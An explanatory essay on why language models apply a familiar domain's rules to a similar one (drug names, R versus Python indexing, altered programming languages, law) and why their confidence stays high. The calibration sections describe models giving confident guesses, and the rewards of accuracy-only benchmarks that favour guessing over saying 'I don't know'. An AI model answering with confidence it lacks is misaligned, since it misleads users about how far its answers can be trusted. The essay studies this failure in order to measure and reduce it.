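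A medicine's name can mislead a model even when the model isn't confusing it with a similar name. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models, most of them small, for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took the names literally or listed only the herb in the name. One model also listed licorice as an ingredient in 153 of the medicines, although only 55 contain it. Licorice is a familiar ingredient that many other medicines do contain, but the errors don't show that the model was confusing a medicine with any particular one of them.

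With spoken prescriptions, the mix-up can happen before a language model receives any text. If a doctor says "hydroxyzine" and transcription software writes "hydralazine", the model may give a correct answer about the wrong drug. Software that defaults to common words when the sound is unclear could also replace a rare drug's name with a common one. Its errors would then tend to go in one direction, from rare names to common ones, just as interference errors tend to go in one direction.

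### Treating one drug as two

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. For example, Paxil is a brand of the antidepressant paroxetine, so a model that warns against combining paroxetine with another medicine should give the same warning about Paxil. If it doesn't, it has failed to transfer knowledge that applies in full. This is not interference, because both names refer to the same drug and the same rules apply.

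Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all long superseded, handled brand and generic names for cancer drugs. The models matched the two names correctly 84% to 97% of the time. But when GPT-3.5 had to attach words to the names, its odds of calling a drug effective were 1.43 times as high for the brand name as for the generic. The two newer models showed no significant difference in most of these comparisons.

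When the models wrote freely about each drug, they instead described it more positively under its generic name. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive), GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 0.67 for brand names and 0.95 for generic names, and GPT-4o's averaged 0.93 and 1.00. It is therefore hard to say that the models favored either kind of name, but the results do show that changing the name could change the answer.

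In a more practical test, the models had to pick which of four drugs would interact badly with another. They scored below 26% with both brand and generic names, and Gallifant and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models may not have known the interactions under either name. The lack of a significant difference therefore isn't evidence that they treated the names alike.

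A model has to recognize that hydroxyzine and hydralazine are different drugs, though their names differ by only three letters, and that Paxil and paroxetine are the same drug despite their very different spellings. Training it to pay closer attention to spelling could help with the first pair without helping with the second.

### How a model reads a name

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into tokens and gives each one a number, so the model doesn't usually read a word letter by letter. Common words often get a single token, while rarer ones, including many drug names, are split into several.

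One hypothesis is that shared tokens make drug names harder to tell apart. Suppose a model receives hydroxyzine as "hyd", "roxy" and "zine", and hydralazine as "hyd", "rala" and "zine". Only the middle token differs. If the model has rarely seen one of the names, the shared tokens might lead it to recall facts about the other drug.

Tokens could also make similar names easier to distinguish. For example, if the software splits hydroxyzine into "hydro" + "xyzine" and hydralazine into "hydral" + "azine", the names have no tokens in common, and the model receives two unrelated pairs of numbers. These are made-up splits, and real ones vary from model to model. Capitals also affect how a word is split, so a model may receive hydrOXYzine as a very different sequence from hydroxyzine.

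Mo and colleagues found no significant link between how three models split a drug's name into tokens and how much they relied on its ending. This is some evidence that tokenization doesn't cause errors based on endings, but it doesn't show whether shared tokens make models confuse two real drugs. A direct test could use pairs of names that look equally similar to people and compare models that split them into shared tokens with models that don't.

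Mo and colleagues gave OLMo a nonsense name and replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from when it processed a name with a real ending. This made the model more likely to choose the type of drug the ending implied. In the early layers, the effect was strongest at the last token of the name, which suggests that the model combines the name's parts there before it works out an answer.

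### Checking the drug against the diagnosis

If two drugs have similar names but different uses, the patient's diagnosis can reveal a mix-up. An order for hydralazine looks wrong if the patient has itchy skin and normal blood pressure. In *Using drug knowledgebase information to distinguish between look-alike-sound-alike drugs*, Cheng, Salazar and colleagues (2018) measured how many pairs this check could separate. They used a commercial database to look up the uses of 278 pairs from the ISMP list, then grouped the uses into broad categories.

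Of the 278 pairs studied, 165 (59%) had no use in common, 58 (21%) had some uses in common and 55 (20%) had all their uses in common. Nearly half of the last group had the same active ingredient and entered the body the same way. Adderall and its slow-release version, Adderall XR, are one example. Checking the diagnosis can't catch a mix-up between these drugs, because they treat the same conditions and differ in how the drug is released. For pairs with some uses in common, the check works only if the patient has a condition that just one of the drugs treats.

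The 59% is a share of pairs, and the check may catch a much larger or smaller share of actual mistakes. Some pairs cause far more mix-ups than others, and patients often have more than one condition. Suppose doctors mistakenly order hydralazine for 100 patients who need hydroxyzine for itching. If 40 of them also have high blood pressure on their records, hydralazine will look suitable for those 40, and the check can flag at most 60 of the mistakes. If doctors instead order hydroxyzine for 100 patients who need hydralazine for high blood pressure, and only 10 have itching or anxiety on their records, the check can flag up to 90. The check works best when few of the patients have a condition that the mistakenly ordered drug treats.

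Galanter and colleagues studied a check of this kind at a hospital and its clinics in Chicago. When a doctor ordered certain drugs for a patient with no matching condition on record, the computer displayed an alert. The doctor could add a diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order. To find mix-ups, the researchers looked for canceled orders that the same doctor replaced within five minutes with a similarly named drug for the same patient. Two clinicians then reviewed the records and excluded any case in which the first drug might have been appropriate.

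Out of 127,458 alerts, 176 stopped a mix-up, or about one in 724. In 100 of these cases, the doctor ordered inhaled fluticasone when the patient needed the nasal spray. The check can tell them apart, even though they share an ingredient, because one treats asthma and the other allergies. Only two of the 176 cases involved hydralazine and hydroxyzine. Hydralazine triggered alerts but hydroxyzine didn't, so the system could catch that mix-up only when the doctor ordered hydralazine by mistake.

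The alerts also caught mistakes that the best-known list of confusable names at the time would have missed, because it included only three of the 39 pairs involved. At least two of the other pairs, hydralazine with hydromorphone and hydrochlorothiazide with hydroxyzine, are on the 2024 ISMP list.

Nobody knows how many mix-ups the alerts failed to stop, so we can't tell from the study what share of mistakes the check catches. It is also unclear how much the diagnosis mattered. Galanter and colleagues suggest that an alert may work partly by making a busy doctor pause and look again.

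The same check could apply to a language model that drafts prescriptions, but the list of uses would have to come from a separate database. If the model did the checking itself and wrongly treated hydroxyzine as a blood pressure drug, it would approve hydroxyzine for a patient with high blood pressure. Even with a reliable database, the check covers only what a drug is for. If the model correctly chose hydroxyzine for itching but gave the dose for hydralazine, the order would pass.

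## Why models fall back on the familiar rule

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If a question about R looks much like thousands of questions about Python, the model will assign a high probability to the kinds of answers that followed the Python questions. On this account, interference errors happen because the familiar rule appeared much more often in the training data.

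### The odds in favour of the familiar rule

Suppose a model's training data contains 10,000 passages that use Python's rule for negative indexes and 100 that use R's. Before anyone names a language, the odds favour Python's rule by 100 to 1.

Now the user writes "In R". Half of the R passages contain this phrase, and so do 1% of the Python passages, perhaps because they compare the two languages. That leaves 50 R passages and 100 Python passages. The phrase is 50 times as common in the R passages, yet Python's rule still leads by 2 to 1:

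100 ÷ 50 = 2.

Suppose the question also contains `<-`, which R programmers use to give a variable a value. If this second cue is as strong as the first and independent of it, 25 R passages and one Python passage remain, which favors R's rule.

If Python's answer is twice as likely as the alternative, a model that always gives the most likely answer would give Python's every time, while one that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities would give it two times in three.

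Real gaps in training data can be much larger than 100 to 1. Sharma and Chopra report that Python had between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public GitHub repositories as the strange languages they tested. At 340 to 1, two cues of the same strength would put the target rule ahead by about 7 to 1. At 60,000 to 1, the familiar rule would still lead by 24 to 1 after two cues, and the target would need a third to get ahead.

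The sum leaves out several things. Cues are rarely independent. A passage that says "In R" is also more likely to contain `<-`, so the second cue usually adds less than the first. The repository figures measure how common each language is, but the odds depend on how often each rule appears. Writers may explain a divergent rule unusually often because it catches people out, which would make its odds better than those of the language as a whole. Instruction tuning may also give a language's name much more weight.

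The sum also assumes that the model has learned exactly how much each cue should count. With only a few R passages to learn from, it may not have.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested the effect of frequency by training models on data they had built. They use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge. In one of their examples, if "Happy New Year" is much more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

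They measured this with a relative hallucination rate, written here as H:

H = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt).

If a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, H is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The numerator is the rate of interference errors among all answers to the rare prompt, whereas the interference share is their rate among wrong answers only.

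The researchers built statements from randomly chosen tokens and trained models on them from scratch, so the models had no earlier associations to fall back on. The common statements outnumbered the rare ones by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. The results fitted the formula

H = α log(P / P₀),

where P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. On this formula, every doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to H, so going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1 does as much harm as going from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1.

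The invented calculation gives a similar curve over part of its range. With one cue worth 50 to 1, a model that picks answers in proportion to their odds would give the familiar answer 33% of the time at an imbalance of 25 to 1, 50% at 50 to 1 and 67% at 100 to 1. Each of these doublings adds about 17 percentage points. The rate can't exceed 100%, so the increase slows at greater imbalances, and the straight line in the formula must also stop fitting at some point.

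However, the phrase "In R" is only a partial clue in the calculation, because it sometimes appears in Python passages. In the experiment, the distinguishing words fully determined the answer, so a perfect learner would have made no errors at any imbalance. The models still made errors. It seems that when one rule is rare, the model also fails to learn how much weight to give the words that indicate it.

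Zhang and colleagues tested the formula outside random tokens by using it to predict the errors of existing models that they fine-tuned on made-up facts about places, times and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which is like predicting 46% when the true figure is 50%. That is a good result, but the researchers had set the proportions of the training data themselves. Nobody can count every passage in a commercial model's training data that expresses a particular rule of R, so the formula can't predict how often such a model will get that rule wrong.

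H also rose in the same way as the whole prompt grew longer relative to its distinguishing words. This agrees with an earlier finding by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, the thought experiment in which a cat may be alive or dead until someone looks. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as if the cat had gone in alive. A programmer who mentions R once at the top of a long prompt might have the same problem, although most of the evidence comes from much shorter texts.

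Common knowledge also overshadowed rare knowledge more in larger models than in small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and merge rare facts into common patterns. But their large and small models trained on the same data, whereas a large commercial model has usually trained on more text, including more about rare subjects, so the result is no reason to expect more interference errors from today's largest models.

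### Changing the rules of a language

When a model gets a rule of the programming language R wrong, it is hard to tell whether it ever knew the rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a language and stating the new rules in the prompt. If the model still applies the old rules, a lack of information can't be the reason.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on a version of Python that counts from one. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) tested them on programs that swap the names of Python functions. If a program swaps `len` and `print`, for example, `len("hi")` displays the word instead of measuring it. Larger models handled the swapped names worse than smaller ones.

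In a newer test, reported in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a complete set of formal rules for a small language that resembles C, and asked them for the final value of every variable in programs written in it. One version of the language swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced them with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

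Both versions require the model to look up what a symbol means, but only the first gives it a familiar meaning to ignore. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, the strange characters should have been at least as hard. These are some of the results for short programs, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Ordinary symbols | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |
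| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 48 | 2 |

Most of the models could read the rules, since nearly all of them matched formal rules with plain descriptions almost perfectly in a preliminary test. Reasoning step by step greatly improved the weaker models' results with ordinary symbols, but their results with swapped symbols stayed near zero.

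The researchers don't report how many wrong answers would have been right under the ordinary meanings, so the share of errors caused by interference from the familiar rules is unknown. But several quite different models all scored 2% to 4% with swapped meanings, possibly because they ignored the new rules completely and were right only when a program gave the same result under both sets of rules.

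How the rules are written also matters. When symbols had swapped meanings, QwQ almost completely failed to set the familiar meanings aside if the rules described execution in very small steps, scoring 7%, but it scored 71% with a notation that described larger steps. Program length matters too. On machine-generated programs of about 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with ordinary symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with swapped ones.

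A simpler test, however, suggests that familiar meanings may not be the main problem. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, swapped meanings lowered the typical score by 19 percentage points, and new symbols lowered it by 32. If familiar meanings were the main problem, swapping them should have lowered scores more than new symbols did.

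The task itself may explain the reversal. The programs contained five kinds of error, such as using `break` outside a loop or using a variable before declaring it. Swapping the operators changes the appearance of only one of the five, division by zero, because `*` now means division. Programs with that error made up one-sixth of the test, so a model that always read `*` as multiplication would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27. The new symbols replaced many more clues, including the words `break` and `continue`, and models got worse at identifying errors that involve those words. The 32-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how strongly models tend to fall back on a familiar meaning.

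The best evidence on current models comes from *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026). The paper introduces two small languages, both with unusual symbols for arithmetic and comparison. One has ordinary `if` and `while` statements. In the other, `if_in` runs its second branch when the condition is true, and `while_in` repeats as long as the condition is false. Five models received the rules and ran 100 pairs of programs in each language. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both programs right.

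The researchers also compared the rules each model listed as it ran a program with the rules that actually applied. The last two columns show how closely they agreed, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Pairs right, ordinary rules | Pairs right, inverted rules | Steps matched, ordinary rules | Steps matched, inverted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 99% | 100 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 93% | 100 | 77 |
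| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 91% | 98 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 73% | 95 | 87 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 55% | 94 | 59 |

The best current models can follow a rule that contradicts a very familiar one, at least when the prompt states the new rule and the program is short. The differences of one pair for GPT-6.1 Sol and three for Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's fall of 17 points is less likely to be. The match between listed and actual steps fell much further for some models, but this is weaker evidence because a model can run a program correctly and still label the steps badly.

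The models also had to judge whether the two programs in a pair always gave the same result, and in every pair they did. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 99% of the time with ordinary rules and 83% with inverted ones, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 91% to 66%. So a model that applies a rule well in a single run can still make mistakes when it has to reason about every possible run.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong outputs match what ordinary `if` and `while` would have produced. This would be simple to check by running the same programs under the ordinary rules and comparing the results. The names `if_in` and `while_in` also remind the model at every step that something is different, whereas `x[-1]` gives a model writing R no such reminder.

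### A learned rule that models used less

In all of these experiments, the unfamiliar rule was in the prompt, but a model writing R usually has to rely on what it learned in training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment closer to that situation. The researchers invented a language called Python 4, in which `xs[-1]` returns everything except the first value, as in R.

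The researchers trained three models on invented documents about Python 4, such as a scientist's notebook describing a bug. They then trained the models on up to 1,024 examples, most of them solutions to Python 4 problems. The examples demonstrated four of the language's unusual rules, including counting from one and ending every line with two semicolons, but not four others, one of which was the rule for negative indexes.

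The table shows how often each model used that rule on questions designed to require it.

| Model | Python 4 text in training | Before the examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B | 200 million tokens | 93.0% | 93.8% | 71.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B | 40 million | 26.6% | 37.5% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 41.4% | 40.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 million | 23.4% | 24.2% | 8.6% |
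| Gemma 4 12B | 40 million | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The column before the examples fits the frequency account, since GLM-4.5-Air used the rule more than three times as often with five times as much text about Python 4. But the larger models also did better with the same amount of text, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with random tokens. Size may make it easier both to pick up a new rule and to absorb it into an old one, and which effect is stronger could depend on the material.

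Frequency alone doesn't easily explain the last column. The examples contained no competing rule for negative indexes, yet the larger models used the Python 4 rule much less after training on 1,024 of them. The models may have learned from the examples that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes, and so gone back to Python's rules for everything else. Or they may have partly forgotten the negative-index rule. Asking them to state it after the extra training would help show which explanation is right.

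Most conditions involved a single training run, so small differences, such as 93.0% versus 93.8%, are not meaningful. A model can also avoid using a rule without breaking it. On longer Python 4 problems, the models often avoided the undemonstrated features, for instance by multiplying two tables of numbers step by step instead of using the `@` operator.

The decline matters outside invented languages because developers often train a general model further on a narrow set of examples. If the examples cover only some of the differences between a small language and its neighbour, the model might become more reliable on those differences and less reliable on the rest.

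### What happens inside the model

Models seem to represent similar programming languages in similar ways. In *Beyond Language Boundaries*, Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 39,900 short pieces of code in 19 languages, covering 21 features such as loops and function definitions. They used another model to turn each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The languages fell into six families, including one made up of C, C++, Java and Swift and another of Haskell and Scala. Go was closest to the other languages on average, and Haskell was the most distant.

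The embeddings came from a separate model, so they don't directly show how a model represents programming languages while it writes code. Yun and colleagues cite a study by Kargaran and colleagues that examined neurons in language models and found similar groups of languages, with C, C++ and C# close to Java.

The families also helped predict which language would be useful to train on. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 15.5-billion-parameter code model on either Java or Python, then tested it on four less common languages. Java helped more with Kotlin and Swift, and Python helped more with AppleScript. The largest gain was in describing what Swift code does, where training on Java raised the score by 19.83% relative to the original model.

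All of this is positive transfer. Sharing a representation with Java could also make it harder for a model to keep Swift's rules separate where the two languages differ, but the experiment couldn't have detected this. The model had to summarize code or find code that matched a description, and misreading one rule would rarely change either answer. If shared representations do cause interference, errors should follow a neighbour's rules more often when the two languages are close together in the embeddings. A tester could check this by measuring the interference share for many language pairs.

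Whether a model answers a question can depend on whether it recognizes the name in it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a movie. Changing these patterns changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The patterns also disrupted parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to where the answer forms. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which recognizing a name switches off a default tendency to decline.

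If something similar happens with programming languages and laws, it would help explain why a model answers instead of refusing when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model has been trained on plenty of text about R, so it will recognize the name, and that may be enough to prevent a refusal even if the model never learned what a minus sign does inside R's brackets. The same could happen with an obscure provision of a well-known country's law. This is a guess, because Ferrando and colleagues studied facts about individual people and works. It also doesn't explain why the model's answer follows Python's rule in particular.

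### Three explanations

A model that answers 30 to the R question may never have learned R's rule. In that case, Python's rule is its best guess, and often a sensible one, since related languages agree on most things. This is the most likely explanation for much of the trouble older models had with Gleam and MoonBit, which barely existed when those models were trained. It could also explain why the smallest Gemma model almost never used Python 4's rule for negative indexes.

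The model may instead have learned R's rule but assign a higher probability to Python's when it writes the answer, as in the calculation where Python still leads by 2 to 1. The altered-language experiments are good evidence that this can happen, because the prompt contained the right rule and the model sometimes used the familiar one anyway. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary questions, since a rule in the prompt may affect the answer differently from one learned in training.

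Third, the model may have learned both rules but not which language each belongs to. For example, it might have read that a minus sign can leave a value out, in a passage that never mentioned R. This explanation has the weakest evidence. CrossLex's matching questions seem to test it directly, but models' low scores on them may be due more to the format than to confusion between legal systems.

A single wrong answer fits all three explanations, so a tester needs to ask other questions about the same rule to tell them apart. The table shows what each one predicts.

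| Test | Never learned | Outcompeted | Not tied to its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the target's rule and an invented one, with no domain named | About chance | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Say which of two domains a stated rule belongs to | About chance | Mostly right | About chance |
| Answer again after a reminder of the domain that doesn't state the rule | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |

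For the R example, the question in the first test might be whether any programming language uses a minus sign to leave out a value, or to double it. In the second, it might be whether leaving out a value is R's rule or Lua's. Python shouldn't be one of the choices, because a model that has learned Python's rule could find the answer by elimination. The third test could add "Remember that this is R, not Python" to the original question.

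Stating the rule in the prompt is a less useful test because it should reduce errors under all three explanations. It supplies the missing knowledge, links the rule to the right language and strengthens the rule relative to Python's.

The three causes can also occur together. A model might never have learned one of R's rules, and might have learned another but still apply Python's instead, so testers need to look at each rule separately before averaging the results. A model can also learn a rule only partly. If it has seen the rule only a few times, it may recognize it on a multiple-choice test but fail to recall it while writing code.

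The Chinese law experiment by Huang and colleagues came closest to applying the second and third tests. The models could usually tell old provisions from new ones, and a reminder raised their scores. Both results fit the explanation that the models had learned the correct rule but applied a more familiar one instead. The reminder helped Claude Opus 4.6 less than the others, so it may have learned the older provisions well enough to recognize them but not to recall them.

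## Why confidence stays high

Interference errors would do less harm if models expressed more doubt when they made them. A programmer who reads that `x[-1]` has a 60% chance of returning 30 in R will probably check. A tester can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading the probability it assigns to its answer, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answer stays the same. All three measures can stay high when a model applies a rule from the wrong domain, and the usual way of checking these measures can miss the problem.

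### What an average hides

Suppose a model takes an invented test of 1,000 questions and gives 90% confidence on every one.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 900 | 90% | 92% | −2 points |
| Similar target domain | 100 | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 87.3% | 2.7 points |

The model's confidence is 45 points too high on the target domain but less than three points too high overall, so the model looks well calibrated. The overall error is small because familiar questions outnumber target-domain questions nine to one, and the model's slight underconfidence on the familiar ones offsets part of its overconfidence on the rest.

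The usual summary of calibration is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the last part is the gap between the bin's average confidence and its accuracy. In the invented test, every answer falls into the same bin, so the ECE is 2.7 points. Calculated by group, it is 2 points for the familiar questions and 45 for the target. Even the weighted average of the two, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 45 = 6.3 points, looks mild, so the tester has to report the target's figure separately.

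Real models show the same pattern. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) tested LLaMA-65B, an early open model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model's calibration error was lower on the whole exam than on most of the individual subjects. In an example with five subjects, the combined error was 0.02, but the error for virology alone was three and a half times as high. Part of such a difference is noise, because calibration error adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. But the researchers found the same pattern in a dataset with larger samples.

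A tester may not know which groups of questions to check. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a system to find groups on which a model was too confident or not confident enough, without giving it any subject labels. They applied it to 12 base models and four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, calibration error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than it was overall, and that group held an average of 41% of the questions. In several model families, calibration varied more between groups as the models got larger.

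A stricter standard, **multicalibration**, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. Such a model can still be perfectly calibrated overall. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out that a tester can calibrate each group separately if the groups don't overlap. But groups often overlap. The question about `x[-1]`, for example, belongs to the groups for R, indexing and divergent rules.

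### The case for borrowing

When a model has never learned a rule of the target domain, it is sensible to try the corresponding rule from a similar domain. If the similar domain shares 80% of the target's rules, a model that always uses them will be right on 80% of the target's rules, far more often than if it guessed at random. A programmer who wants a quick first draft may well prefer an answer produced this way to a refusal.

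This is a good argument for giving the borrowed answer, but not for giving it with 95% confidence. If borrowing is right 80% of the time, the model's confidence should be 80%.

Even 80% confidence is right only for a model that can't tell which rules diverge. Asked one question about each of 100 rules, such a model would be perfectly calibrated overall but would still give 80% confidence to the 20 answers it got wrong. A model that has learned that R and Python treat negative indexes differently should have almost no confidence in Python's rule for R, even if it can't remember R's. People's questions may also involve divergent rules more often than an even sample would. Programmers often look up whatever has just surprised them, and if half of their questions concern divergent rules, borrowed answers will be right only half the time.

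Whether an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that tests state this cost in their instructions. A model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. It gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is

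p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With p at 80%, borrowing earns an average of 0.6 points per question at a threshold of 50% and 0.2 points at 75%. At 90% it loses a full point per question, so the model should decline.

### What tests reward

Most tests have no such penalty. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would score 30 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore get models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same argument and attributes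 hallucinations to both accuracy-based tests and the original training in predicting the next word.

This explains why models answer when they could decline, but it doesn't fully explain why they sound so sure. A test that only checks which option the model picked gives no extra points for claiming 95% confidence. But later training seems to damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

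Even a perfectly calibrated model can be very confident in the wrong rule. Kalai and colleagues describe an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about women and men are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

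Now suppose 99 of every 100 such sentences are about men. The model will learn to continue with "his" at 99% confidence and will be right 99% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but when the sentence is about a woman, it is still 99% confident in "his" and always wrong. Modern models can use the whole prompt, but one that gives too little weight to the words "In R" could be confident in Python's rule for much the same reason.

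### When every sample agrees

Asking a question repeatedly often exposes a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. **Sampling agreement** measures how often the model repeats its most common answer. **Semantic entropy** is a related measure that first groups answers by meaning, so that "30" and "the last value, 30" count as the same. It is

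H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered the same multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. That was above the system's limit of 1.34, so it passed the question to another model, which correctly answered B.

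If a model answers 30 to the R question all five times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for five correct answers. The more strongly the model favors Python's rule, the more often this happens, and the less likely sampling is to catch the error. If the probability of Python's answer is two-thirds, all five samples will give it only 13% of the time, so disagreement among them will usually reveal some doubt. If the probability is 99%, all five will give it 95% of the time.

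*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the paper that made semantic entropy well known, limits its claims to arbitrary wrong answers. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may give the right protein on one attempt and a similar wrong one on the next. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently because of false training data, as well as "systematic failures of reasoning or generalization". Applying a familiar domain's rules to a similar but different one fits the second description well.

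In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly semantic entropy does on consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 more responses, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. They scored each detection method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors did not.

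Common misconceptions are a similar case, because a model may have read the wrong answer many times. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The parallel is only partial, because Python's rule correctly answers a different question. Unanimous errors also occur outside trick questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong.

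Reasoning before answering can make the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. For each problem, he calculated the probability that two wrong answers would match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that gave a particular answer a. If three of four wrong answers match, C is 6/12, or 0.5. With reasoning switched on, C rose for both sizes on all five benchmarks, typically by about 0.13. For the larger model on a ten-option exam, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

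Reasoning still helped overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. But when a reasoning model was wrong, agreement among its samples was a less useful sign of the error. C and the interference share both measure whether errors cluster, but C doesn't show what they cluster on. It would be just as high if the model kept making the same arithmetic mistake.

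Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because students collected the data separately and didn't record which version of the model they used.

A second model can sometimes reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), single models sometimes wrote the same faulty program every time, and combining three programs from each of two models exposed much of this false agreement.

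Checking one model's answer against another's may work less well when the error comes from a borrowed rule. Nearly all models were trained on far more Python than R, so two of them could easily apply the same Python rule to R. Eleven of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested on Taiwanese law gave the same wrong answer to the inheritance question, although nobody knows whether that answer came from a borrowed rule.

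### Agreement and error in legal answers

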